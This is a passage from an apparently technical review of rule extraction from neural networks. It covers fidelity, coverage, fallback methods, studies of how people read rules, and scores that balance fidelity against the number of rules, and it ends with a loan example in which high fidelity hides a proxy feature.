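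Thirteen errors are too few to give a precise figure, and the drop was smaller on the larger Adult income data, from 94.9% to 85.5%. Still, Lal and Mithal have good reason to measure this separately, because people often want an explanation so they can find out why a model goes wrong.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear formula to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The formula had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the recorded costs. The network scored 0.87 against the recorded costs, and a linear regression fitted directly to them scored 0.78. Both linear models use the same features, so the gap between them probably comes from systematic errors in the network, which the formula copied.

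### Fidelity depends on where you measure it

Overall fidelity is the average of the fidelity in each region, weighted by the share of test points that fall there. Suppose one region holds 90% of the test cases but only 10% of the input space. If the rules match the network on 99% of points in that region and 60% of points elsewhere, their fidelity is about 95% on the test cases but about 64% on random points from the whole space. The higher figure measures how well the rules match the network on typical cases, and the lower one measures how well they match it across all possible inputs.

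In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), a study of how to copy a model by querying it, one copy of a network gave the same answer as the original on 98.2% of test cases and 94.3% of random points, so it disagreed about three times as often on random points. With ten times as many queries, both figures rose above 99.9%. The copy could in principle match the original exactly because both networks had the same design, but a short list of boxes usually can't, however many queries the extractor makes.

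Random points can also be impossible. Burger varied rows of the Adult data by adding random noise to five numerical features, and about 73% of the new rows broke a physical constraint, mostly through negative capital gains or losses. If a person has no gains or losses, the noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75% of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Box extractors avoid this fault if they draw points only inside the surrounding box, because the box stops at the lowest recorded value. Like TREPAN, they can still produce unlikely combinations of values.

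#### Near the boundary

Fidelity is usually lowest close to a decision boundary. For the network that outputs A when y is greater than x, fifty boxes give an error of 1%, and every misclassified point lies within 0.02 of the diagonal, measured vertically. That band makes up about 4% of the square, so fidelity is about 75% inside it, compared with 99% overall. These close decisions are often the ones that people dispute.

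Burger measured a similar effect with local surrogates. The black box was a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained to separate two interlocking crescents. Burger chose 50 points where the network's predicted probability was close to 0.5 and fitted a logistic regression around each one. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 within 0.3 of the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the evaluation points were that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure. At the chosen points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

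#### After the data change

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example of how a shift in the data can lower fidelity. Two features always have the same value, the black box outputs yes when the second is at least zero, and the surrogate's rule uses the first instead. Fidelity is 100%, although the rule uses a feature that the black box ignores. If the features become independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, fidelity falls to 50%. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls the agreement between outputs measured here external fidelity, to distinguish it from internal fidelity, which requires the surrogate to reach its decisions in the same way as the black box.

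Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on real data by extracting rules from a five-layer network with data from one state, school district or county, then measuring fidelity again on data from another. They compared MUSE, an existing method for extracting rule sets, with their own method, ROPE, which searches for rules that match the black box even under the worst of a range of small shifts in the data. The version of ROPE shown here clusters the data, then fits a rule set to each cluster.

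| Data (rows) | MUSE, training data | MUSE, shifted data | ROPE, training data | ROPE, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail (31,000) | 75% | 59% | 82% | 77% |
| School graduation (19,000) | 66% | 51% | 73% | 71% |
| Diabetes (22,000) | 79% | 61% | 84% | 78% |

MUSE loses 15 to 18 percentage points and ROPE loses 2 to 6. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because the first figure in each pair comes from the training data. Even so, rules that match a model in one hospital system may not describe the same model well in another.

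Eshbaugh tested a linear surrogate of a network trained on California housing data from only the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 in the lowest tenth. In the highest tenth, fidelity was still about 0.65, so it did not reveal that the network had become less accurate than the surrogate at predicting house values.

Similar gaps appear in language models. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to match brackets, then simplified their internal representations, in one case by clustering them. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar bracket patterns but less so on new ones. Another simplification slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested brackets, much as Omlin and Giles's automata outperformed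 their networks on long strings.

Fidelity can also differ between groups of people within a data set. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that the fidelity of global surrogates for a subgroup differed from the average by up to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of cases from each subgroup.

### How many cases an estimate needs

For an agreement rate, the sample size follows from a standard formula. If the true fidelity is p and you want to be 95% confident of an estimate within a margin m, you need about

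n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent test cases. For a fidelity of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. The number of features doesn't matter, but the cases must have played no part in building the rules.

Many published comparisons fall well short of this. The Iris experiments on coverage used 75 test flowers, and 73 matches out of 75 are compatible with a true fidelity between about 91% and 99%.

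Fidelity is easier to measure than accuracy because the labels come from the network, so there is no need to wait for real outcomes such as loan repayments. *Stealing Machine Learning Models* found that 10,000 random points were enough for stable estimates, which is consistent with the formula.

Estimating fidelity in regions with few cases requires a far larger sample. If only 4.3% of cases fall close to a boundary, a sample of 864 contains about 37 of them. To estimate a fidelity of 90% near the boundary to within 2 points, you'd need about 20,000 cases in total, or a way to generate cases there.

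### Coverage by volume and by test cases

Researchers measure coverage either by volume, as a share of the surrounding box, or by test cases. Sabbatini and colleagues reported both for ITER and GridEx:

| Data set (features) | ITER, volume | ITER, test cases | GridEx, volume | GridEx, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTI1, artificial (2) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power plant (4) | 91.8% | 90.9% | 93.8% | 100% |
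| Airfoil noise (5) | 97.9% | 98.3% | 43.2% | 98.7% |
| Energy efficiency (8) | 83.5% | 96.7% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Gas turbine (10) | 76.6% | 93.3% | 84.0% | 100% |
| Wine quality (11) | 62.3% | 92.2% | 13.0% | 99.9% |

The two measures differ most for GridEx on the energy efficiency data. GridEx discards only boxes without training cases, and test cases from the same dataset tend to fall where the training cases did. ITER's boxes fill more than eight times as much of the input space as GridEx's but still miss 3.3% of the test cases.

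Low volumes are less of a concern when there are many features. A single box that spans 75% of the range of each of eight features fills only 10% of the space, and much of the rest consists of combinations that may never occur.

Coverage of 100% on test cases gives little information about unusual inputs, because a random test set contains very few of them. GridEx leaves 90.3% of the box surrounding the energy data uncovered. If the network gives absurd answers there, neither the rules nor their fidelity score will show it.

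*NN2Rules* gives evidence that empty regions can matter. The method derives an exact rule list from a network's weights. Lal and Mithal also tested a shorter list without the rules that no training case satisfies, which is much like dropping empty boxes. On a table of nursery-school applications, this cut the list from 280 rules to 242 and left fidelity at 98.5%. On the test cases that the network got wrong, fidelity fell from 100% to 53.1%, because the dropped rules described many of the network's mistakes.

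Fidelity and coverage also need to be reported together, because when rules leave some cases uncovered, researchers usually measure fidelity only on the covered ones. Deleting a list's worst box could therefore raise its fidelity. In Sabbatini and Calegari's Iris experiment, ITER matched the black box on 97% of the flowers it covered, compared with 92% or 93% for CReEPy, which covers every flower. But ITER covered only 93% of the 75 flowers, so it matched the black box on about 91% of the total, slightly fewer than CReEPy.

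### Answers for uncovered inputs

Sabbatini and Calegari's chapter on complete coverage compares several ways to predict outputs for inputs that no box covers. The simplest is a default rule, which predicts the most common class or the mean output of the training data. The others use the prediction of the nearest box and differ in how they measure the distance to it. Rule stretching, which Eineborg and Boström proposed in 2001, is an earlier method based on a related idea.

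| Fallback | Distances to compute per box, with n features | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | None | The most common class may depend on how the data happened to be split |
| Nearest centre | 1 | A small box wins over a large one whose edge is closer |
| Nearest barycentre (the mean of the training cases in the box) | 1 | The same happens if the cases are spread evenly through the boxes |
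| Nearest corner | 2ⁿ | An input beside the middle of a long side is far from both corners |
| Nearest edge midpoint | n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ | An input near the corner of a large box is far from the midpoints |
| Nearest of p points on each edge | (p − 2) × n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ | The cost grows quickly, and with three or more features an input facing the middle of a side can be far from every edge |

For example, suppose there is one feature and two boxes, from 0 to 10 and from 12 to 13. An input of 10.5 is 0.5 from the large box and 1.5 from the small one. But the centres are at 5 and 12.5, so the nearest-centre method assigns the input to the small box.

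Points on the edges reduce such mistakes, but with seven features and three points per edge the method computes 576 distances for each box. None of this sampling is necessary. The exact distance from an input to a box takes one short calculation per feature. If feature i has limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the input lies outside them by

dᵢ = max(lᵢ − xᵢ, 0, xᵢ − uᵢ)

and the distance to the box is √(d₁² + … + dₙ²). This is cheaper than checking corners and has none of the failures that come from box size. It still depends on the units of the features, so they need a common scale first.

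### What the fallbacks achieve

Sabbatini and Calegari tested the fallbacks on their Iris and power-plant rules. The Iris scores are agreement rates and the power-plant scores are R².

| Data and extractor | Test cases covered | Score on covered cases | With default rule | With nearest box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, ITER, 3 rules | 93% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Iris, GridEx, 6 rules | 92% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
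| Iris, GridEx, 3 rules | 92% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Power plant, ITER, 4 rules | 58% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Power plant, ITER, 13 rules | 93% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Power plant, GridEx, 3 rules | 99% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The nearest box is clearly better than the default rule. On the Iris data, each extractor left five or six flowers uncovered. Judging by the scores, the default rule matched the black box on none of these flowers, and the nearest box matched it on all of them. How distance was measured made no difference there and little on the power-plant data, so Sabbatini and Calegari recommend one of the methods that need the least computation. The methods did differ in a separate illustration that used only the two petal measurements. Only the method with five points per edge classified both uncovered flowers correctly, but two flowers are too few to choose a method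 by.

These tests are also easy because the uncovered cases come from the same tables as the covered ones, and many probably lie just outside a box. They don't test how well the nearest box works for an input far from all the data.

### Whether a fallback explains anything

An ordinary box rule is based on the network's outputs inside the box. A fallback applies that rule outside the box, where the extractor may never have queried the network, so it is a guess about what the network does there. For a house larger than any in the data, the nearest box gives the price of a somewhat smaller house. The network may have learned that prices keep rising with size, or it may return an absurd price. In either case, readers could mistake the fallback rule for an explanation of the network's output.

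Sabbatini and Calegari argue that the fallback leaves readability unchanged because the number of boxes stays the same. But the printed conditions no longer determine when a rule applies. To find the rule for an input outside every box, a reader has to compare its distances to all the boxes, and the resulting boundaries between rules are usually slanted or curved. HEx's outermost default box also covers everything, but it keeps the conditions as intervals.

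Rather than guess, anyone who still has the network can query it on the uncovered input and compare its output with the nearest box's. They can also query it throughout the gaps and add boxes where the outputs differ. A fallback is more useful when the rules are meant to replace the network, since a deployed model has to return something. Even then, the program should mark the answer as a fallback. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of models that adapt to context, recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, and inputs outside every box are easy to flag.

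## Comprehensibility and what it costs in fidelity

A program can compute fidelity and coverage from test cases, but comprehensibility depends on who is reading the rules and why. Researchers usually count the rules instead, on the only partly correct assumption that fewer are easier to read. It is also only partly right that a shorter list must match the network less well, as researchers often assume.

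### What the counts leave out

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists three things, besides the number and length of the rules, that make them harder to follow: the number of different features, the overlap between rules, and the number of distinct values a condition can take. *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) treats how to measure rule quality as an open problem.

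An experiment on the Iris flowers from 2023 shows how much a rule count can hide. Sabbatini and colleagues trained a nine-nearest-neighbours model on half of the 150 flowers, extracted rules from it with three methods, and tested them on the other half:

| Extractor | Rules | Conditions in total | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 3 | 12 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GridEx | 3 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
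| CART | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

ITER and GridEx produce the same number of rules with the same fidelity, but each ITER rule has four conditions and each GridEx rule has one. ITER's rule for setosa requires a sepal length of 4.4 to 7.9 centimetres, a sepal width of 2.2 to 4.1, a petal length of 0.8 to 2.4 and a petal width of 0.1 to 2.5. GridEx's rule requires only a petal length of 0.8 to 2.2.

Three of the four conditions in each ITER rule are identical across all three rules, so they don't help tell the species apart. A program could print them once above the list, as the range of flowers the rules apply to, and ITER's rules would then be about as easy to read as GridEx's. CART's rules have the fewest conditions, but they only work when applied in order.

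Counting rules also makes methods with linear outputs look simpler than they are. On the first StairwAI data set, which has five features, GridREx needed three rules and CART four. But each GridREx rule can have ten interval limits, five coefficients and a constant, so three rules can contain up to 48 numbers. CART's tree has seven, made up of three cut points and four outputs. GridREx's three rules therefore aren't necessarily easier to read than CART's four. The extra numbers may well be worth it, since GridREx had about a tenth of CART's error. A formula can also give information that a constant can't, such as that the predicted price rises by 2,000 per square metre.

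When rules overlap, a reader can understand each one and still not know what the whole list predicts. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) studies "negative overlap", where rules that predict different classes apply to the same case. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) that combine the contributions of all the rules that apply. To trace one prediction, a reader has to find every such rule. Some use the same features but push the prediction in opposite directions, and others have nested thresholds, so their contributions add up without a single clear boundary.

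With disjoint boxes, at most one rule applies to a case (apart from cases exactly on an edge), and that rule is the whole reason for the prediction. In an ordered list like CReEPy's, the reason also includes the fact that no earlier rule applied.

A rule's comprehensibility also depends on the features it uses. A condition on the brightness of one pixel is as short as a condition on age, but it means much less to a reader. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) therefore writes its rules in terms of broader features, each standing for many small ones. It uses the number of rules as a proxy for comprehensibility but warns that comprehensibility also depends on the application and the reader's expectations, which makes a general measure difficult.

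### Experiments with people

Johan Huysmans, who led the ITER paper, later ran a well-known experiment on how people read rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and gives the outcome for each. Business students with no experience of any of these formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent.

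Participants answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats, and most preferred them. The tables were "single-hit", meaning each case matches exactly one entry, as in a partition into disjoint boxes. That may have helped, but the formats differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. In every format, larger models led to less accurate and less confident answers.

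Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested the size of trees more directly. Their survey had 98 questions, and 52 people answered all of them, while another 17 answered only the 30 classification questions. The participants were students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists. They also rated 11 trees for difficulty, and the average ratings had these correlations with the trees' structure:

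| Property of the tree | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branches per node | 0.17 |

Each leaf of a tree is one rule, so this result strongly supports counting rules. But the largest of these trees had only ten leaves, and on average people rated none of them as difficult. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the result to more complex trees.

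For people answering a particular question, the number of leaves mattered less than the depth of the deepest leaf they had to consult. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected one applicant may therefore care more about the length of the matching rule than about the total number of rules.

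Presentation mattered as well. The same 52 people compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one tree is much more comprehensible than the other:

| Preferred tree | Other tree | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |

Drawing the tree as a diagram made a bigger difference than cutting it from ten leaves to four. The coloured style had an unfair advantage because participants had already used it throughout the first part of the survey. The result still matters for box extractors because PSyKE prints its rules as plain Prolog text.

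The readers' background made a large difference on hard tasks. When asked to find something unexpected in a tree, experts answered correctly 89% of the time and students 64%. In simple classification the two groups were much closer, and 97.6% of all answers were correct. A study that only tests students on classification could easily miss these differences.

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote artificial rule sets so that they could vary one property at a time. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw a situation, the rules and a recommendation, and checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output. Other versions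 introduced one to five new concepts or repeated the same conditions on several lines.

Nearly every kind of added complexity slowed participants down. Adding lines or new concepts slowed them much more than repeating conditions did. They also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next. This is some evidence against preferring the list with the shortest rules, but it concerns chains of definitions, which box rules don't have.

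The best format for presenting rules probably depends on the task, since experiments have favored different formats. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes one in which people interpreted unordered rules faster and more accurately than "if, else if" lists. In another, trees supported investment decisions better than tables did. In a third, structured "if, else if" text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for a given outcome.

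Researchers have cited the same study both for and against the claim that smaller models are easier to understand. In that study, from 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, uses it as evidence against the assumption that shorter rules are easier to understand. But according to the sentence he quotes, understandability was in some cases "negatively correlated" with size, which would mean that smaller models were easier. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study as evidence that smaller models are easier to understand, while Narayanan and colleagues cite it for the opposite conclusion.

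Predicting what a model will do also differs from knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an AI's output followed a known rule about local peaks and troughs. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct explanations and predicted the output with at least 80% accuracy, 12 stated the rule, 9 stated a wrong rule and 2 saw no pattern. Among people who saw explanations that were 85% correct, 17 stated the rule, but only 8 of those predicted the output with at least 80% accuracy. The scoring of stated rules was rough, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, and the rule was not a box rule. Even so, testing only whether people can apply rules may overestimate how well they understand the model.

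The number of rules predicts how hard small models are to read if they have the same format and features. It is much less reliable for comparing a tree with an ordered list, or constants with formulas. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) notes that nobody had yet fully studied how different kinds of complexity affect understanding.

### The case for a trade-off

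The usual argument is that greater fidelity makes a list of rules harder to read because it makes the list longer. Smaller boxes fit the network better, since its output varies less inside each one, but it takes more of them to cover the same space.

The first half can be made exact. Let E(k) be the lowest error against the network that any list of k disjoint boxes can reach on a given set of cases. Then

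E(k + 1) ≤ E(k)

The lowest error possible with k boxes, E(k), never rises as k grows. If one box in the best list of k is cut in two and both halves keep the old output, the new list has k + 1 rules and makes the same predictions, so the best list of k + 1 rules is at least as good. The values of E(k) form a frontier, and no extractor can have a lower error with the same number of rules.

Take again the network that simply outputs its one input x. With constant outputs, its frontier is 1/(4k):

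| Rules | Lowest mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.01 |

The first four extra rules reduce the error by 0.20, and the next twenty reduce it by only 0.04. Adding rules has similarly diminishing returns when the class boundary is diagonal.

The trade-off between fidelity and readability also depends on the kind of rule. One rule with a linear output matches this network exactly, so there is no trade-off here. If the rule's formula is easy enough to read, GridREx can improve both fidelity and readability, as it did on several of the StairwAI data sets.

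### More rules with less fidelity

The inequality applies to the best possible list of each length. An actual extractor finds some list, which may be far from the best, and a longer one can be worse. Sabbatini and colleagues ran GridEx on the Iris model with eight different settings:

| Rounds | Slices per cut feature | Relevance needed for a cut | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | above 0.85 | 3 | 0.90 |
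| 1 | 8 | above 0.85 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 10 | above 0.85 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 | above 0.85 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 8 | above 0.85 | 6 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 10 | above 0.85 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5 | above 0.75 | 8 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | above 0.75 | 11 | 0.69 |

The longest list is by far the worst. Its accuracy against the recorded species is also 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the best three-rule list. The gap in fidelity between the two is about 21 of the 75 test flowers, too many to attribute to chance. The best three-rule list is at least as short and at least as faithful as every other list in the table, so choosing among these eight involves no trade-off between length and fidelity.

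The position of the cuts probably explains most of this. Petal lengths in the Iris data run from about 1 to 6.9 centimetres. Two rounds of two slices can cut that range only near 2.5, 3.9 and 5.4, but GridEx's best setting put the boundary between versicolor and virginica at 4.8, and ITER put it at 4.7. The 11-rule list has an F1 score of only 0.39 for versicolor. Its score for setosa also falls, to 0.87, which is harder to explain because a cut near 2.5 should separate setosa from the other two species.

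ITER's results support the same conclusion. Its lists of three or four rules had a fidelity of 0.87 with a step of 0.10, while lists of three, four and six rules all reached 0.97 with a step of 0.07. The smaller step let ITER place the edges of its hyper-rectangles better, and adding more rules did not increase fidelity.

A larger surrogate can also fit its training cases better and new cases worse. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots the fidelity of three kinds of surrogate against the number of features they may use. It warns that adding features past a shallow peak in such a curve makes the explanation less faithful. The curve for FLEX, the method it proposes, keeps rising, but the comparison favours FLEX because its fidelity is measured on the cases it was fitted to, while the other two methods are tested on new cases. An extractor with access to the network can reduce this kind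 of overfitting by querying the network on more points.

Some ways of lengthening a rule list can't lower its fidelity. Lal and Mithal start with a list that predicts "no" for every case and add rules from the exact list that NN2Rules derives from the network. Each added rule covers only cases to which the network answers "yes", so adding it can only reduce the number of cases where the list and the network disagree, or leave it unchanged.

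To measure how much fidelity is lost by making rules readable, researchers would have to know the highest fidelity possible at each level of simplicity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests that exact solvers could produce surrogates with the best possible balance of fidelity and simplicity, under limits on depth or the number of conditions. Without such a solver, researchers can at least run each extractor at several sizes. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* argues against judging an explanation method by a single point on the trade-off, but many comparisons between box methods use only one list per extractor and data set.

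### Setting the trade-off with θ, depth and tuners

Users of box extractors mainly control the trade-off through the error threshold θ and the maximum depth, or number of rounds. A lower θ makes the extractor refine more boxes, and a greater depth lets it refine them further. Neither setting fixes the number of rules in advance. In the Iris experiment, the number of rules ranged from 3 to 11 with θ fixed at 0.1, because of the other settings. CART is simpler to control, since the user can ask for at most four leaves.

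Sabbatini and Calegari wrote two programs to search for good settings. PEDRO tunes GridREx, and they have also used it for GridEx. It works in four steps:

1. Start from 25 ways of slicing the features, 2 with the same number of slices for every feature and 23 that depend on relevance. Drop any that would create too many boxes.
2. For each slicing scheme and number of rounds, set θ to 0.9 times the black box's own mean absolute error, and run the extractor.
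3. Raise θ step by step. Stop when only one rule is left, when the error has grown too much, or when several attempts in a row bring no improvement.
4. Report the list with the fewest rules, the list with the lowest error, and the list with the best combined score.

In step 3, Sabbatini and Calegari measure the change from r₁ rules with error E₁ to r₂ rules with error E₂ as

1 − r₂/r₁ + E₁/E₂

and count it as an improvement if the result is above 1. This simplifies to r₂E₂ < r₁E₁, so PEDRO accepts a higher threshold when the number of rules times the error goes down. Going from 10 rules with an error of 2 to 6 rules with an error of 3 counts as progress, because the product falls from 20 to 18.

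The formula for deciding whether another round is worthwhile seems to contain a mistake. Higher values are supposed to be better, but the formula includes the factor 1/(1 − E₂/E₁)^0.1, which is larger when the extra round reduces the error less. The factor is 1.07 if the round halves the error and 1.58 if it reduces the error by only 1%.

CRASH does a similar job for CReEPy. It tries both ExACT and CREAM and allows more and more clusters, starting from two, until the result stops improving or it reaches a limit (ten by default). For each number of clusters it searches for a good θ and depth. To save time, it uses at most 100 training cases per cluster. Sabbatini and Calegari define the best settings as those with the lowest value of

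error × ⌈rules × Ψ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number, and the user chooses Ψ, which is 0.1 by default. Suppose that one list has 2 rules and an error of 3, and another has 8 rules and an error of 2:

| Ψ | 2 rules, error 3 | 8 rules, error 2 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × ⌈0.2⌉ = 3 | 2 × ⌈0.8⌉ = 2 | 8 rules |
| 1 | 3 × ⌈2⌉ = 6 | 2 × ⌈8⌉ = 16 | 2 rules |

With Ψ = 0.1, every list of up to ten rules has the same factor of 1, so only the error matters. An eleventh rule raises the factor to 2, so it has to halve the error to be worth adding. It is hard to imagine a reader who would find ten rules as easy to understand as one, but eleven twice as hard. The choice between the two lists in the table also changes abruptly, as the 8-rule list still wins at Ψ = 0.125 but loses just above that value.

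The choice of Ψ can also change how methods rank on real results. On the third StairwAI data set, CReEPy had 3 rules and an error of 7.9, while GridREx had 4 rules and an error of 6.6. GridREx scores better with Ψ = 0.1, but CReEPy scores better with Ψ = 1 (23.7 against 26.4, where lower is better).

PEDRO's combined score is almost the same, error × ⌈2 × rules × RTO⌉, where RTO is its name for the readability trade-off.

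### One number for everything

Sabbatini and Calegari (2023), in *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics*, discuss two scores for comparing rule lists from any extractor. Both are products, and lower is better:

Q = p × c × r

FiRe = p × ⌈r/ψ⌉ × r^0.05

The predictive loss p is, for example, the mean absolute error or 1 minus the accuracy, and r is the number of rules. The coverage loss c is 2 minus the coverage, so it is 1 for a list that covers everything. FiRe, short for "fidelity vs. readability", leaves coverage out. Its last factor is a small penalty that separates lists on the same rounding step, and it grows by only 12% when the number of rules rises from 1 to 10. FiRe divides by ψ while CRASH multiplies by Ψ, so readability matters less as ψ grows but more as Ψ grows.

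They tested the scores on another set of rules for the Iris flowers. These are some of the results:

| Extractor | Rules | Accuracy | Coverage | Q | FiRe, ψ = 1 | FiRe, ψ = 2 | FiRe, ψ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CReEPy, two features | 3 | 0.97 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| CART | 3 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GridEx | 3 | 0.96 | 95% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
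| GridEx | 6 | 0.98 | 43% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

CReEPy's list comes first under every score. Of the two GridEx lists, the longer one leaves 57% of the input space without a rule, yet its FiRe score is equal to the shorter one's when ψ is 1 or 3, and better when ψ is 2. Sabbatini and Calegari defend leaving coverage out of the score by arguing that some users care mainly about accuracy and readability. But a user who wants to know what the model does would hardly consider these two lists equivalent.

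The effect of ψ is also erratic. A higher value should always make the number of rules matter less. With ψ = 2, the rounded factors for 3 and 6 rules are 2 and 3, so the longer list is penalized by 50%. With ψ = 3, they are 1 and 2, so the penalty rises to 100%.

Multiplying the losses causes trouble when one of them is very small. The setosa rule in the 2023 comparison is right about every test flower it covers. If someone deletes the other two rules and measures the loss only on covered flowers, p is 0, and so are Q and FiRe. The remaining rule then gets the best possible score while covering only a third of the flowers. Q includes a coverage factor, c, but it has no effect when another factor is 0. Even when no factor is 0, c can never exceed 2, so leaving nearly the whole space uncovered counts no more than doubling the number of rules.

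Sabbatini and Calegari consider a loss of zero practically impossible. A model that predicts real outcomes is unlikely to reach it, but a rule list that exactly reproduces a network has zero loss against that network. An exact list of three rules and an exact list of ten thousand would both score 0.

Small losses also make the scores sensitive to chance. With 75 test flowers, one more mistake adds about 0.013 to p. For a list with a loss of 0.02, that raises the score by two thirds, about as much as increasing the number of rules from 6 to 10.

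For the network that outputs x, the lowest error with k rules and full coverage is 1/(4k), so Q is 1/4 for every k and can't be used to choose between 1 rule and 25. With ψ = 1, FiRe is k^0.05/4, which is lowest for a single rule. That rule always predicts the mean, 0.5, so it describes none of the variation in the network's output. The best list has five rules with ψ = 5 and ten with ψ = 10. For this network, choosing ψ amounts to choosing the number of rules, so the user might as well choose that number directly.

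Sabbatini and Calegari want a single score because comparing several measures by eye is subjective and because an automatic tuner needs a value to minimise. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker because choosing ψ is also subjective, and its consequences are harder to see than those of choosing between "3 rules, 96%" and "6 rules, 98%". They also concede that judging readability only by the number of rules is superficial, and they plan to include each rule's complexity. Their later score, ICE, lets users set separate weights for predictive performance, readability and completeness (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2025). Another score, WInd, includes user feedback. Both are more flexible, but the ranking still depends on how someone weighs one aim against another.

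An extractor can avoid choosing weights by keeping every rule list that no other list dominates. One list dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining lists form a Pareto front. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) takes this approach, but works quite differently from the 1995 method of the same name. The 2026 method breeds rule sets with a genetic algorithm and scores each separately on its agreement with a neural network and its total number of conditions. The user can then see how much agreement is lost with each reduction in length.

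They tested it on medical data about breast cancer, heart failure and diabetes, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and report that the second aim made the rule sets much shorter. But a condition in these sets can multiply a feature by a coefficient, raise it to a power and compare it with another feature, so "age above 40" and "0.7 × age² above cholesterol" each count as one condition. When several rules apply to the same case, the prediction is the class with the largest total coefficient. The front shows the trade-off between agreement and length, but a shorter set may still be harder to follow.

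## Whether extracted rules explain the network

People extract rules because they want to understand the network. Ciatto and colleagues describe extraction as a way to inspect a model, so that its designer can figure out how it behaves. The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. The rules give the same outputs as the network.
2. People understand the rules.
3. So people understand the network.

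The first two statements are true only within limits. Rules that match a network on familiar data can match it much less well after the data change, and people can predict a model's outputs well while having the wrong idea of its rule. Even if both statements were completely true, whether the conclusion follows would depend on what "understand the network" means. The argument works if it means being able to predict the network's outputs, since someone who understands the rules can do that. It fails if understanding means knowing which features the network uses or how it computes its answer. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the term "functional understanding" for knowing what a thing does without knowing how. They think this is what methods that ignore a model's internals are best suited to provide,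 and pedagogical box extractors are such methods.

### The right outputs from the wrong features

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. All but 10 of the first group live north of a river, and all but 10 of the second live south of it. The bank's network ignores addresses, approving everyone in the first group and refusing everyone in the second. Someone then extracts the rule "IF the applicant lives north of the river THEN approve, otherwise refuse." It matches the network on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 98%.

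A reader would conclude that addresses affect the bank's decisions. A refused applicant might then move north, and the network would refuse them again. The 20 mismatches are a clue that something is wrong, but a reader could easily dismiss them as ordinary approximation error.

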